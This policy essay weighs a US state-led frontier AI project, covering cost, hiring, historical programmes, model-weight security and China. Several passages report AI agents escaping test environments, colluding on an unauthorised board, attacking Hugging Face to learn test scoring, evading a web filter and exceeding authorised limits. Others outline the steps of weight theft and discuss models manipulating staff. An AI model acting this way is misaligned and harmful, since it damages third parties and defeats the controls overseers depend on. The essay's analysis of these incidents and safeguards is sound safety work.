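| Spending in one year | Share of US output | Amount at 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
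| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| Four companies, planned for 2026 | 2.3% | $725 billion |

The four companies are therefore spending five to six times what the Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year. Their total overstates what they spend on frontier models, because it includes Amazon's warehouses, data centres abroad and computers that serve ordinary business customers. But if only a fifth of it went into training frontier models, that would still be $145 billion.

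The total also leaves out some large investors, such as SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX planned to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report carried by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending would count some money twice, because they rent much of their computing from the big four.

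A state developer could build frontier AI without matching the whole industry. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $50–60 billion, most of it for equipment. One such site would give a government roughly the computing power of a leading developer's largest site in 2026. It would cost less than 1% of the roughly $7 trillion the US government spends each year, or about two-thirds of Britain's yearly defence budget.

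Governments also have a financial advantage, because they can keep funding a project that loses money. The companies' investors are getting nervous. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, they had $36 billion left over. Shareholders' reaction to the four companies' results cut their combined value by almost $900 billion. If investors stopped paying for ever larger data centres, a government might be the only buyer able to continue, but it would be funding them just when private investors had decided that the spending was not worth it.

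### What a national project could train

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how large a model the United States could train if it combined the industry's computing power in one project and spent as much on it, relative to the economy, as it once spent on NASA. They measured computing in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. In 2025 a dollar's worth of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform about 22 billion operations a second, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. They also assumed the project would run all its chips for 100 days at 40% of top speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles the pace. This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A separate calculation based on Nvidia's sales gave about 3 × 10²⁹, and they settled on an estimate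 of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times what they thought xAI had used for Grok 3, the largest known training run at the time, and 10,000 times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this, because power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. They worried more about time, because developers usually work up to a very large training run through a series of smaller ones and cannot do all of these at once.

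The four companies' investment in 2026 is about three times the yearly budget that Berg and Ho imagined for the government, so Apollo-scale public spending would add only about a third to that total. The government has also not started such a project, and little more than a year remains before Berg and Ho's target date.

A merger would still concentrate computing power. Berg and Ho estimated that combining the industry's chips would give the largest project four to five times its previous computing power and bring larger models about a year sooner, even without extra money. But most of those chips are already in use, and if the government used them all for one training run, hospitals, banks and the Pentagon itself would lose much of the AI they now rent. Developers have also found other ways to improve models, such as running a model for longer on each question, so the size of the largest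 training run matters less than it did in 2023.

### Hiring the people

The federal pay scale for most professional staff stops just below $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's employees received an average of about $1.5 million each in company stock in 2025, on top of their salaries. A few top researchers earn far more. The New York Times reported that Meta recruited a 24-year-old researcher that year with an offer of roughly $250 million over four years.

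A national project could afford such salaries. Paying 500 leading researchers $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1% of a Manhattan-sized budget. But the law does not let agencies pay that much, and Congress may not want to explain to voters why government researchers earn several times as much as the president.

Governments have avoided the federal pay scale before by hiring contractors. The University of California ran Los Alamos during the Second World War, and contractors still run most of the Energy Department's laboratories. The contractors' employees are not civil servants, so the scale does not apply to them. The government caps the pay it will reimburse for each contractor employee (at about $670,000 in 2025), but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. A contractor could therefore compete for many good researchers, though probably not for those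 whom Meta pays millions of dollars a year.

Security rules would also slow hiring. In 2024 and 2025 the government took around eight months to grant a typical new top-secret clearance. It normally gives clearances only to citizens, while American AI depends heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, slightly more had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a project that excluded the rest would lose much of the country's AI talent.

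The Manhattan Project was more flexible than this. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, was an Italian citizen and officially an enemy alien when he began the work. But the Army considered Albert Einstein a security risk and turned him away, even though his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt had helped start American atomic research.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best example of successful public recruitment. It offers technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay, and has attracted senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They work with new models before the public sees them and can publish much of what they find. But the institute tests models that companies have trained. A secret training project would offer less freedom to publish, and it would need engineers who have run tens of thousands of chips at once, the staff companies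 are most anxious to keep.

The American government has found it easier to hire AI specialists than to keep them. The Biden administration hired more than 200 within a year of launching a recruitment drive in October 2023. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of recently hired federal workers, reportedly including some of these specialists. It later announced the US Tech Force, which would bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two years. NASA lost roughly one in five employees in 2025, the largest yearly loss in its history. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* reports that NASA hopes to attract engineers from industry, also on two-year contracts. A researcher who waited eight months for a top-secret clearance would spend a third of a two-year contract waiting, unless officials allowed some access in the meantime.

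Money and clearances would matter less in a crisis. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build the bomb first, and some AI researchers might accept lower pay in a comparable emergency. Other researchers have left AI companies because they think the technology is too dangerous to build, and they would not join a government project to build it faster.

### What earlier state programmes achieved

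In January 1942 President Roosevelt secretly approved work on an atomic bomb, and the project tested one in July 1945. Its first budget was about $148 million, but it eventually cost $2.2 billion, almost 15 times as much. The Congressional Research Service notes that congressional leaders gave the project almost unlimited funding in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. Apollo took longer and, after adjusting for inflation, cost over four times as much as the bomb, about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, but NASA landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, as President Kennedy had promised.

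In both cases the government knew exactly what it wanted and was the only customer. No company was close to building either product, so the state did not have to catch up with anyone.

Federal research on energy had neither advantage. After the 1973 oil crisis, officials wanted energy that was secure, cheap and clean, and these aims often conflicted. Private companies and households would have to buy the results. Between 1974 and 2008 the programme cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo, but people generally consider it less successful. One part, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, was supposed to support plants that made fuel from coal and other sources. Congress closed it in 1986 after oil prices fell.

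Governments have also tried to lead AI development before. The Pentagon, through DARPA, spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. It wanted faster chips and AI software for three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The demonstrations had clear goals, but DARPA also hoped that together they would produce general machine intelligence, and they did not. The vehicle could follow a road at low speed but had trouble with changes in light and shadow. In the late 1980s a new manager cut much of the AI work because he doubted that the methods would ever lead to real intelligence.

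Some of the money produced useful results. It supported early research on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University and the development of faster parallel computers. A planning program that grew partly out of DARPA's AI research helped move troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost the government roughly $400 million. It aimed to build computers designed for logic programming, in which a person enters facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Engineers from Japan's large electronics companies built working machines with hundreds of processors. But by then ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a specialized one, and the government gave the software away.

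Both programmes relied mainly on rules and knowledge that people wrote by hand. Neural networks, which learn from examples, later proved much more successful. A government that put most of its AI funding into today's methods could make the same mistake. Private companies could too, but they can go bankrupt and be replaced by others.

| Programme | Was the goal clear? | Was there a single buyer? | Was private industry ahead? | Result |
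|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes, a working bomb | Yes, the US military | No | Bomb tested in 1945 |
| Apollo | Yes, a Moon landing and safe return | Yes, NASA | No | Landing in 1969 |
| Federal energy research | No, several aims conflicted | No | In some technologies | Mixed |
| Strategic Computing | Partly | Mostly, the Pentagon | Increasingly, in ordinary computers | Useful parts, but no general machine intelligence |
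| Fifth Generation | Partly, with a clear design but an uncertain use | No | Yes, in ordinary computers | Working machines, few buyers |
| A state frontier developer today | No, there is no agreed test for AGI | No, unless the model stays secret | Yes | Unknown |

A state frontier developer would start with the same disadvantages as the energy programme and the Fifth Generation project. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to each model to help pay for the next, and their millions of users show them where it fails. A secret government model would also have no income from sales and far fewer users.

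These are only a few famous cases, and a different selection would look somewhat better for governments. The publicly funded Human Genome Project faced a private competitor, Celera, from 1998, and the two announced draft sequences together in 2000. But the public project had started eight years before Celera, while a state AI developer would start years behind. Operation Warp Speed also succeeded even though drug companies knew more than the government, but it paid them to do the work instead of trying to replace them.

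A government would be more likely to succeed with a narrower goal. It could ask for a system that finds and repairs flaws in power station software, for example, and could test whether the system worked. The government would be the main buyer and, unlike companies, it has secret information about attacks. The system would probably still run on a company's model.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

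American officials often compare AI with the atomic bomb. In a 2026 War on the Rocks article, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She finds the comparison useful in some ways and misleading in others.

Gibbons begins by comparing an American president, who can decide alone to launch nuclear weapons, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that other people may use to do great harm. Both have enormous responsibility, but a president faces elections, impeachment and officers who can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer mainly to investors. Gibbons concludes that every developer needs oversight and regulation, which is compatible with either public or private development.

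She also compares the safety of nuclear weapons and AI. The United States guards its nuclear weapons and designs them to prevent unauthorized use, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Even a closed system can fail, and she cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Because AI agents, unlike bombs, can escape on their own, she considers AI much harder to control. A government laboratory would have less reason to release its model widely, but it would face the same problem with agents that do things nobody asked for.

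The main difference between the atomic project and a government effort to build AI is who has the expertise. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government understood the science behind the atomic project. With AI, companies hold most of the knowledge. In a Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze considers the Manhattan Project a model of state-led industrial policy and contrasts it with AI today, where the people in charge are businessmen with large conflicts of interest.

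General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also depended on companies. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. But DuPont had no plutonium business to protect, and Groves decided what it would make. The head of a similar AI project today would have to ask OpenAI or Google to give up its most valuable product, or else spend years trying to reproduce it.

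The Manhattan Project's success does not prove that it was necessary. A commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project and delayed nuclear weapons. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt his greatest mistake.

### What the Energy Department is building

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a state-led AI programme. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes it as a national initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". Darío Gil, the official in charge, wants it to double the productivity of the country's roughly $1 trillion in annual research and development spending within a decade.

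This goal is much harder to check than a Moon landing. Economists disagree about how to measure research productivity, and results can take decades to appear. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil and the directors of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single achievement. That is reasonable for a programme that covers everything from fusion to biology, but the Genesis Mission therefore lacks the single, easily checked goal that most helped the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

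In its first year the mission received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. Universities led 168 of the first 278, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to 12 of the more advanced projects, an average of about $13 million each. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, one team will simulate a fusion device, another will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and a third will try to cut the time needed to design specialised chips from months to minutes. None of the 12 teams is trying to build a general-purpose model that could compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

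FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. The combined $7.5 billion is about what the four big technology companies invest in four days. The industry contribution is mostly products and services, so the total depends partly on how the companies price them.

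Congress has been cautious about funding. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for work on the mission. In early December the department was still on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission. He also disputes reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

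The department has, or will have, a lot of computing power. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Nvidia and Oracle are partners, and industry is to supply part of the investment. If the machine were built as announced and ran a single job for 100 days, it would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations under Berg and Ho's assumptions. That is roughly four times their figure for Grok 3, but less than 1% of what they thought a national project could achieve.

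The Energy Department plausibly has enough computing power to train a model as large as the leading ones of early 2025, but it would have to take the machine away from other scientists for more than three months. It would also need the data and training methods that companies now keep secret, and people who had done such work before. Public institutions can train language models on a smaller scale. Swiss universities did so in 2025 with Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights, though it was well behind the best commercial models when it appeared.

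For now, the department's laboratories mostly use AI that companies have built. In 2025 Los Alamos installed an OpenAI model on Venado, one of its supercomputers, for scientists who work on nuclear weapons. The government owns the laboratory and controls who can use the machine, but it depends on OpenAI for the next version of the model.

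## Would state control make frontier AI safer and harder to steal?

At Los Alamos, OpenAI's model runs on a classified network inside a guarded site. Supporters of a state-led programme want that kind of protection for every frontier model, and some also hope a project without commercial rivals would take fewer risks. Government help would probably make model weights harder to steal. But government agencies have lost valuable secrets, and Congress could require private developers to adopt most of the safeguards a state project would use.

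### How someone could steal a model

To steal a developer's model weights, a hacker could send an engineer a link to a fake login page and collect his password. She could then use a flaw in the company's software to gain administrator rights, find a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected research server, and send it out of the network in pieces.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists each of these steps among 38 methods of attack, along with bribery, hidden devices, armed break-ins and getting a spy hired. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry for the report. A rival can also train an imitation on a model's answers without breaking in, although a secret government model with no public customers would largely avoid that problem.

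By RAND's count, at least one leading model had leaked by 2024, and arguably two: Meta's first Llama model and one from the French developer Mistral. In both cases, someone with permission to use the model apparently leaked it, so better protection against hackers would not have helped.

RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

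| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Tightly controlled access to weights, sweeps for hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on unauthorised devices, four layers |
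| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Multiple layers of security help because an attacker has to get through all of them. An attacker with a 30% chance of passing each layer would get through two layers 9% of the time and four 0.8% of the time. These odds hold only if the layers fail independently, and an administrator who holds the keys to several can defeat them together.

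Limiting how fast data can leave a server would slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could send a two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, yet the server could still send customers about 250,000 tokens a second. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

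RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2026 the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out detailed requirements, but its publication doesn't mean that any developer meets them.

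Outsiders know little about developers' current security. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, noted that developers do not publish their security levels and that some researchers still kept model weights on their own laptops. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, but said its protections at the time were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the best state-backed hackers. OpenAI says it designed its security programme to resist insiders, criminals and nation-states, which describes an aim rather than a test result.

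### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team that searches for surveillance equipment found a recorder in an executive conference room, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025.

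Alfozan faces one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November, and *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (KQED, 2026) reported that prosecutors would ask a court on 3 December to detain him again. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

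Prosecutors allege much more than they have charged, including that he had hundreds of audio files on his computer, dozens of them recordings of OpenAI meetings from September, and that he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government (The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026)). They also allege that he recorded at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. His lawyers say that he has no covert ties to Saudi Arabia and that the US government has no proof he acted for Saudi intelligence services.

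In October, prosecutors wrote that the Saudi engineer suspected of spying on OpenAI might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. OpenAI called the device in the case sophisticated, but The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) cites the Justice Department's description of a thumb-sized development board with a microphone and a memory card.

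OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder is more useful for stealing research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of these methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of a two-terabyte file, but it can't stop employees from passing on what they remember about how to train a better model.

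A government site would probably have made the alleged recording harder, because staff normally leave phones and other electronics outside rooms used for secret work. Alfozan is not an American citizen, so a project that required top-secret clearances would normally not have hired him, though the same rule would exclude many of the researchers the project needed. OpenAI could take some of these precautions itself. The conference room had no security camera when the device was installed, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), and OpenAI added one after finding the device.

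An earlier case at Google shows that an insider can take a lot without hidden equipment. In 2024 prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a software engineer, of uploading more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI data centres while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. He allegedly had a colleague scan his badge so he would appear to be in the office (ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*). A jury convicted him in January 2026.

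### How well governments keep secrets

The Manhattan Project had secret sites, armed guards and strict limits on what each worker knew. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of it.

Modern agencies have had similar failures. In 2016 a CIA employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data on the agency's hacking tools. The upper estimate is the size of 17 copies of a two-terabyte model. The CIA's investigators found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material a year later. The investigators admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known.

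The National Security Agency also lost control of hacking tools, which an anonymous group began to publish in 2016. Other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and in NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion in damage, by RAND's figures. Vetting also creates risks, because somebody has to store the results. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

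These cases do not prove that companies are better at keeping secrets. The best spies target intelligence agencies, the agencies' successes usually stay hidden, and hackers have also broken into Google and Microsoft. But a clearance did not stop Fuchs or the CIA employee, and a state project would need far better security habits than the CIA's hacking unit had.

Merging the developers would reduce the number of targets. If each of five companies had a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same security. But foreign spies would then concentrate on that project, and a successful theft could give them the best methods of all five companies.

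Private companies can also work under strict security rules. American nuclear power plants are mostly private, but federal rules require armed guards who can repel a defined type of attack. Inspectors stage a mock assault on each plant about every three years. Congress could set a similar standard for AI data centres and let intelligence agencies test it by trying to steal model weights.

### When developers' own agents broke into other systems

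A guarded building keeps spies out, but the serious AI accidents of 2026 started inside the developers' own systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

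Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents probed US government websites during the summer. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter meant to block outside websites and put questions to another company's chatbot.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to The Wall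 Street Journal.

A state operator could probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack by running the test on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Government laboratories do this routinely for secret work. The agents might still have conspired, but they could not have reached Hugging Face. Air gaps sometimes fail, however. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive.

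State control would have been much less certain to prevent Anthropic's incidents, which happened because people had set up the tests wrongly. Government staff make such mistakes too. The rules for handling nuclear weapons are among the strictest in any organisation, yet in 2007 the US Air Force accidentally flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

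An air gap would also have prevented the September incident and the probing of government websites. But many developers want agents that can search the internet and use online services, and a model that has never done so in training may be worse at it. A government that wanted such agents would face the same trade-off. A military project might even add to the risk, since it would have more reason to train models to break into other people's systems.

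A private developer can also build an air-gapped test site, and it would cost little compared with a training run. State control would therefore have helped mainly by making isolation compulsory, which a law could do for every developer.

### What a safe central project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance about how to make a single American AGI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should create one. She proposes seven safety features:

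- **Fast reporting.** Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability. They would have an emergency channel to the president and a protected way to dissent.
- **Power to pause.** Any technical employee could stop a training run for a short time, with more senior approval needed to extend the pause.
- **A board with legal authority.** Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts that could forbid a training run or the internal use of a model.
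- **Auditors and risk estimators.** One team would check whether the safeguards worked, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- **A geopolitics division.** Specialists would track foreign AI projects and plan for crises, including the theft of the weights.
- **Research on verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI.
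- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how far AI systems could speed up AI research, and human oversight would increase with their abilities.

The power to pause resembles the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production. For example, an employee who saw a model trying to escape would tell a designated colleague, who would halt the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and the board would make the final decision.

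The board would also vote before training, after the first phase of training, before staff used the model and before access was widened. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she thinks the project would probably have to pause.

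She warns that a central project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present system does. A government that created the project to win a race would have a strong reason to ignore bad safety results, so she wants leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race. The project would also need some staff to measure the risks without being responsible for a deadline. She notes that the project would also concentrate power, but doesn't address that problem.

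Congress could apply nearly all of these features to private developers. It could give a regulator the powers of her board, and several companies already publish thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. A central project would have the special advantage of being able to set a single threshold for pausing without the risk that a domestic competitor would carry on.

### Fewer rivals and fewer critics

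Suppose a developer needs three months to fix a safety problem. If an American rival is one month behind, the developer loses its lead during the delay. If the American companies have merged and the nearest foreign project is nine months behind, the merged project can fix the problem and still be six months ahead, provided the foreign project does not speed up in response.

Rivalry affects developers' promises. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Companies still sometimes stop work despite having rivals, as they did that summer, but the pauses with a stated length lasted only weeks.

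A government project can rush even without a domestic rival. In January 1986 NASA was the only American organisation flying people into space, but it still wanted to keep to its launch schedule. Engineers at a contractor warned that cold weather could damage the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Their managers overruled them, NASA launched Challenger, and all seven astronauts died. An AI project that a president had promised to finish before an election, or before China, would face similar pressure.

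Fewer people would also be able to discover a secret project's mistakes. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research could then publish their findings, and other developers could learn from them. If a classified project had caused the attack, the government could have hidden the project's role from the victim.

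Governments have concealed accidents and risks they took deliberately. In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium plant released a large amount of radioactive iodine into the air for a military experiment. People living nearby did not learn of it until 1986.

The best counterexample is the US Navy, which has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s, with much of the work classified, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. A single office approves the designs, trains the crews and is responsible for safety. Its director serves for eight years, long enough to resist some short-term pressure. But the Navy builds many similar reactors and understands the physics well, whereas AI developers are often surprised by what a new model can do.

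A secret AI project could give outside experts security clearances so that they could criticise it from within, but they would need legal protection from the officials they criticised. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon cut its teams for preventing civilian harm. A president in a hurry could also cut an AI project's safety staff unless Congress had set their powers and budget in law.

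## Does competition with China require a state-led programme?

Competition with China is the most common reason for accepting the risks of a national AI project. The argument has three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a lasting military advantage.
2. China may take the lead from the United States.
3. Only state direction can prevent that.

China is close enough behind the United States in AI that it might take the lead. But a lasting advantage would probably require AI to speed up its own development far more than anyone has yet shown it can. The United States also built its lead with private companies, and an American bid for supremacy might provoke Chinese sabotage.

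### Would a lead last?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. This monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or testing its own bomb. Supporters of the race argument expect AI to be different because it could help to build better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the extreme case, in which AI systems do all AI research, an "intelligence recursion". Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.

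Suppose an American developer reaches this point seven months before a Chinese one, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time the Chinese developer gets there, the American one will have made as much progress as it would have made in almost six years at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in this position could keep inventing weapons faster than its rivals, which would matter more than any single weapon.

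The speed-up might be much smaller, because researchers must test their ideas on chips, and faster thinking does not immediately produce more chips. The leader would also have to keep its methods secret and control AI that other AI had designed. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves consider a recursion a plausible way to lose control. Without a recursion, a seven-month lead gives an army better software for only about seven months, though that could matter in a war.

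### How far behind is China?

Researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in several ways. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and calculates how long Chinese models take to match earlier American ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, made a similar estimate for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Stanford HAI reports ratings from a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, averages scores on difficult tests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measures computing power instead of testing models.

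| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 2023 to 2025 | China 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 | Spring 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| User votes | March 2026 | Best American model rated 2.7% higher |
| Artificial Analysis's index | September 2026 | 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 46.3 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Known AI supercomputers | March 2025 | About 75% of computing power in the US, 15% in China |

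The gap looks smallest in the user votes. At ratings near 1,500, a difference of 2.7% is about 40 points, so users would prefer the American answer roughly 56% of the time. Most people ask questions that several models can answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how models handle the hardest work. Xiaomi reported its own score on the Artificial Analysis index and compared its model with others whose weights are public, so a closed Chinese model may do better. The supercomputer study covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. American developers also hold back some of their strongest models, which could make their real lead larger than public tests show.

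A lead of seven or eight months is therefore a reasonable but uncertain estimate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Catching up in AI is easier than taking the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Copying like this can close much of a gap cheaply, but a developer needs better research or more computing power of its own to get ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind" (from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with an American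 licence, because they were trying to build their own.

### How far does the Chinese state direct its companies?

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has since created an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) and set targets for AI use across the economy. Companies that offer chat assistants to the public must pass a security assessment, and the assistants' answers must reflect "core socialist values". State bodies hold 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. A 2017 law requires all organisations to assist the intelligence services.

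This gives the Chinese government much more power over AI companies than Western governments have. But as far as is publicly known, the government has not merged the developers or taken over their research. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund. Alibaba, ByteDance and several start-ups compete with it and fund most of their own work.

State direction has not always helped Chinese AI developers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and released the model late. The report relies on anonymous sources and covers one case, but it shows how a government can slow a developer by giving it a second goal, such as independence from American chips.

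The best reason to worry is that Beijing could quickly turn its influence into direct command, with little resistance from courts or shareholders. If five American companies equally split 75% of the world's computing power, each would have 15%, as much as China would have if it pooled all of its own. A Chinese merger would therefore strengthen the case for an American one.

Until that happens, the United States has ways to protect its lead without deciding which models companies train. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Better security would also make copying harder.

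### The threat of sabotage

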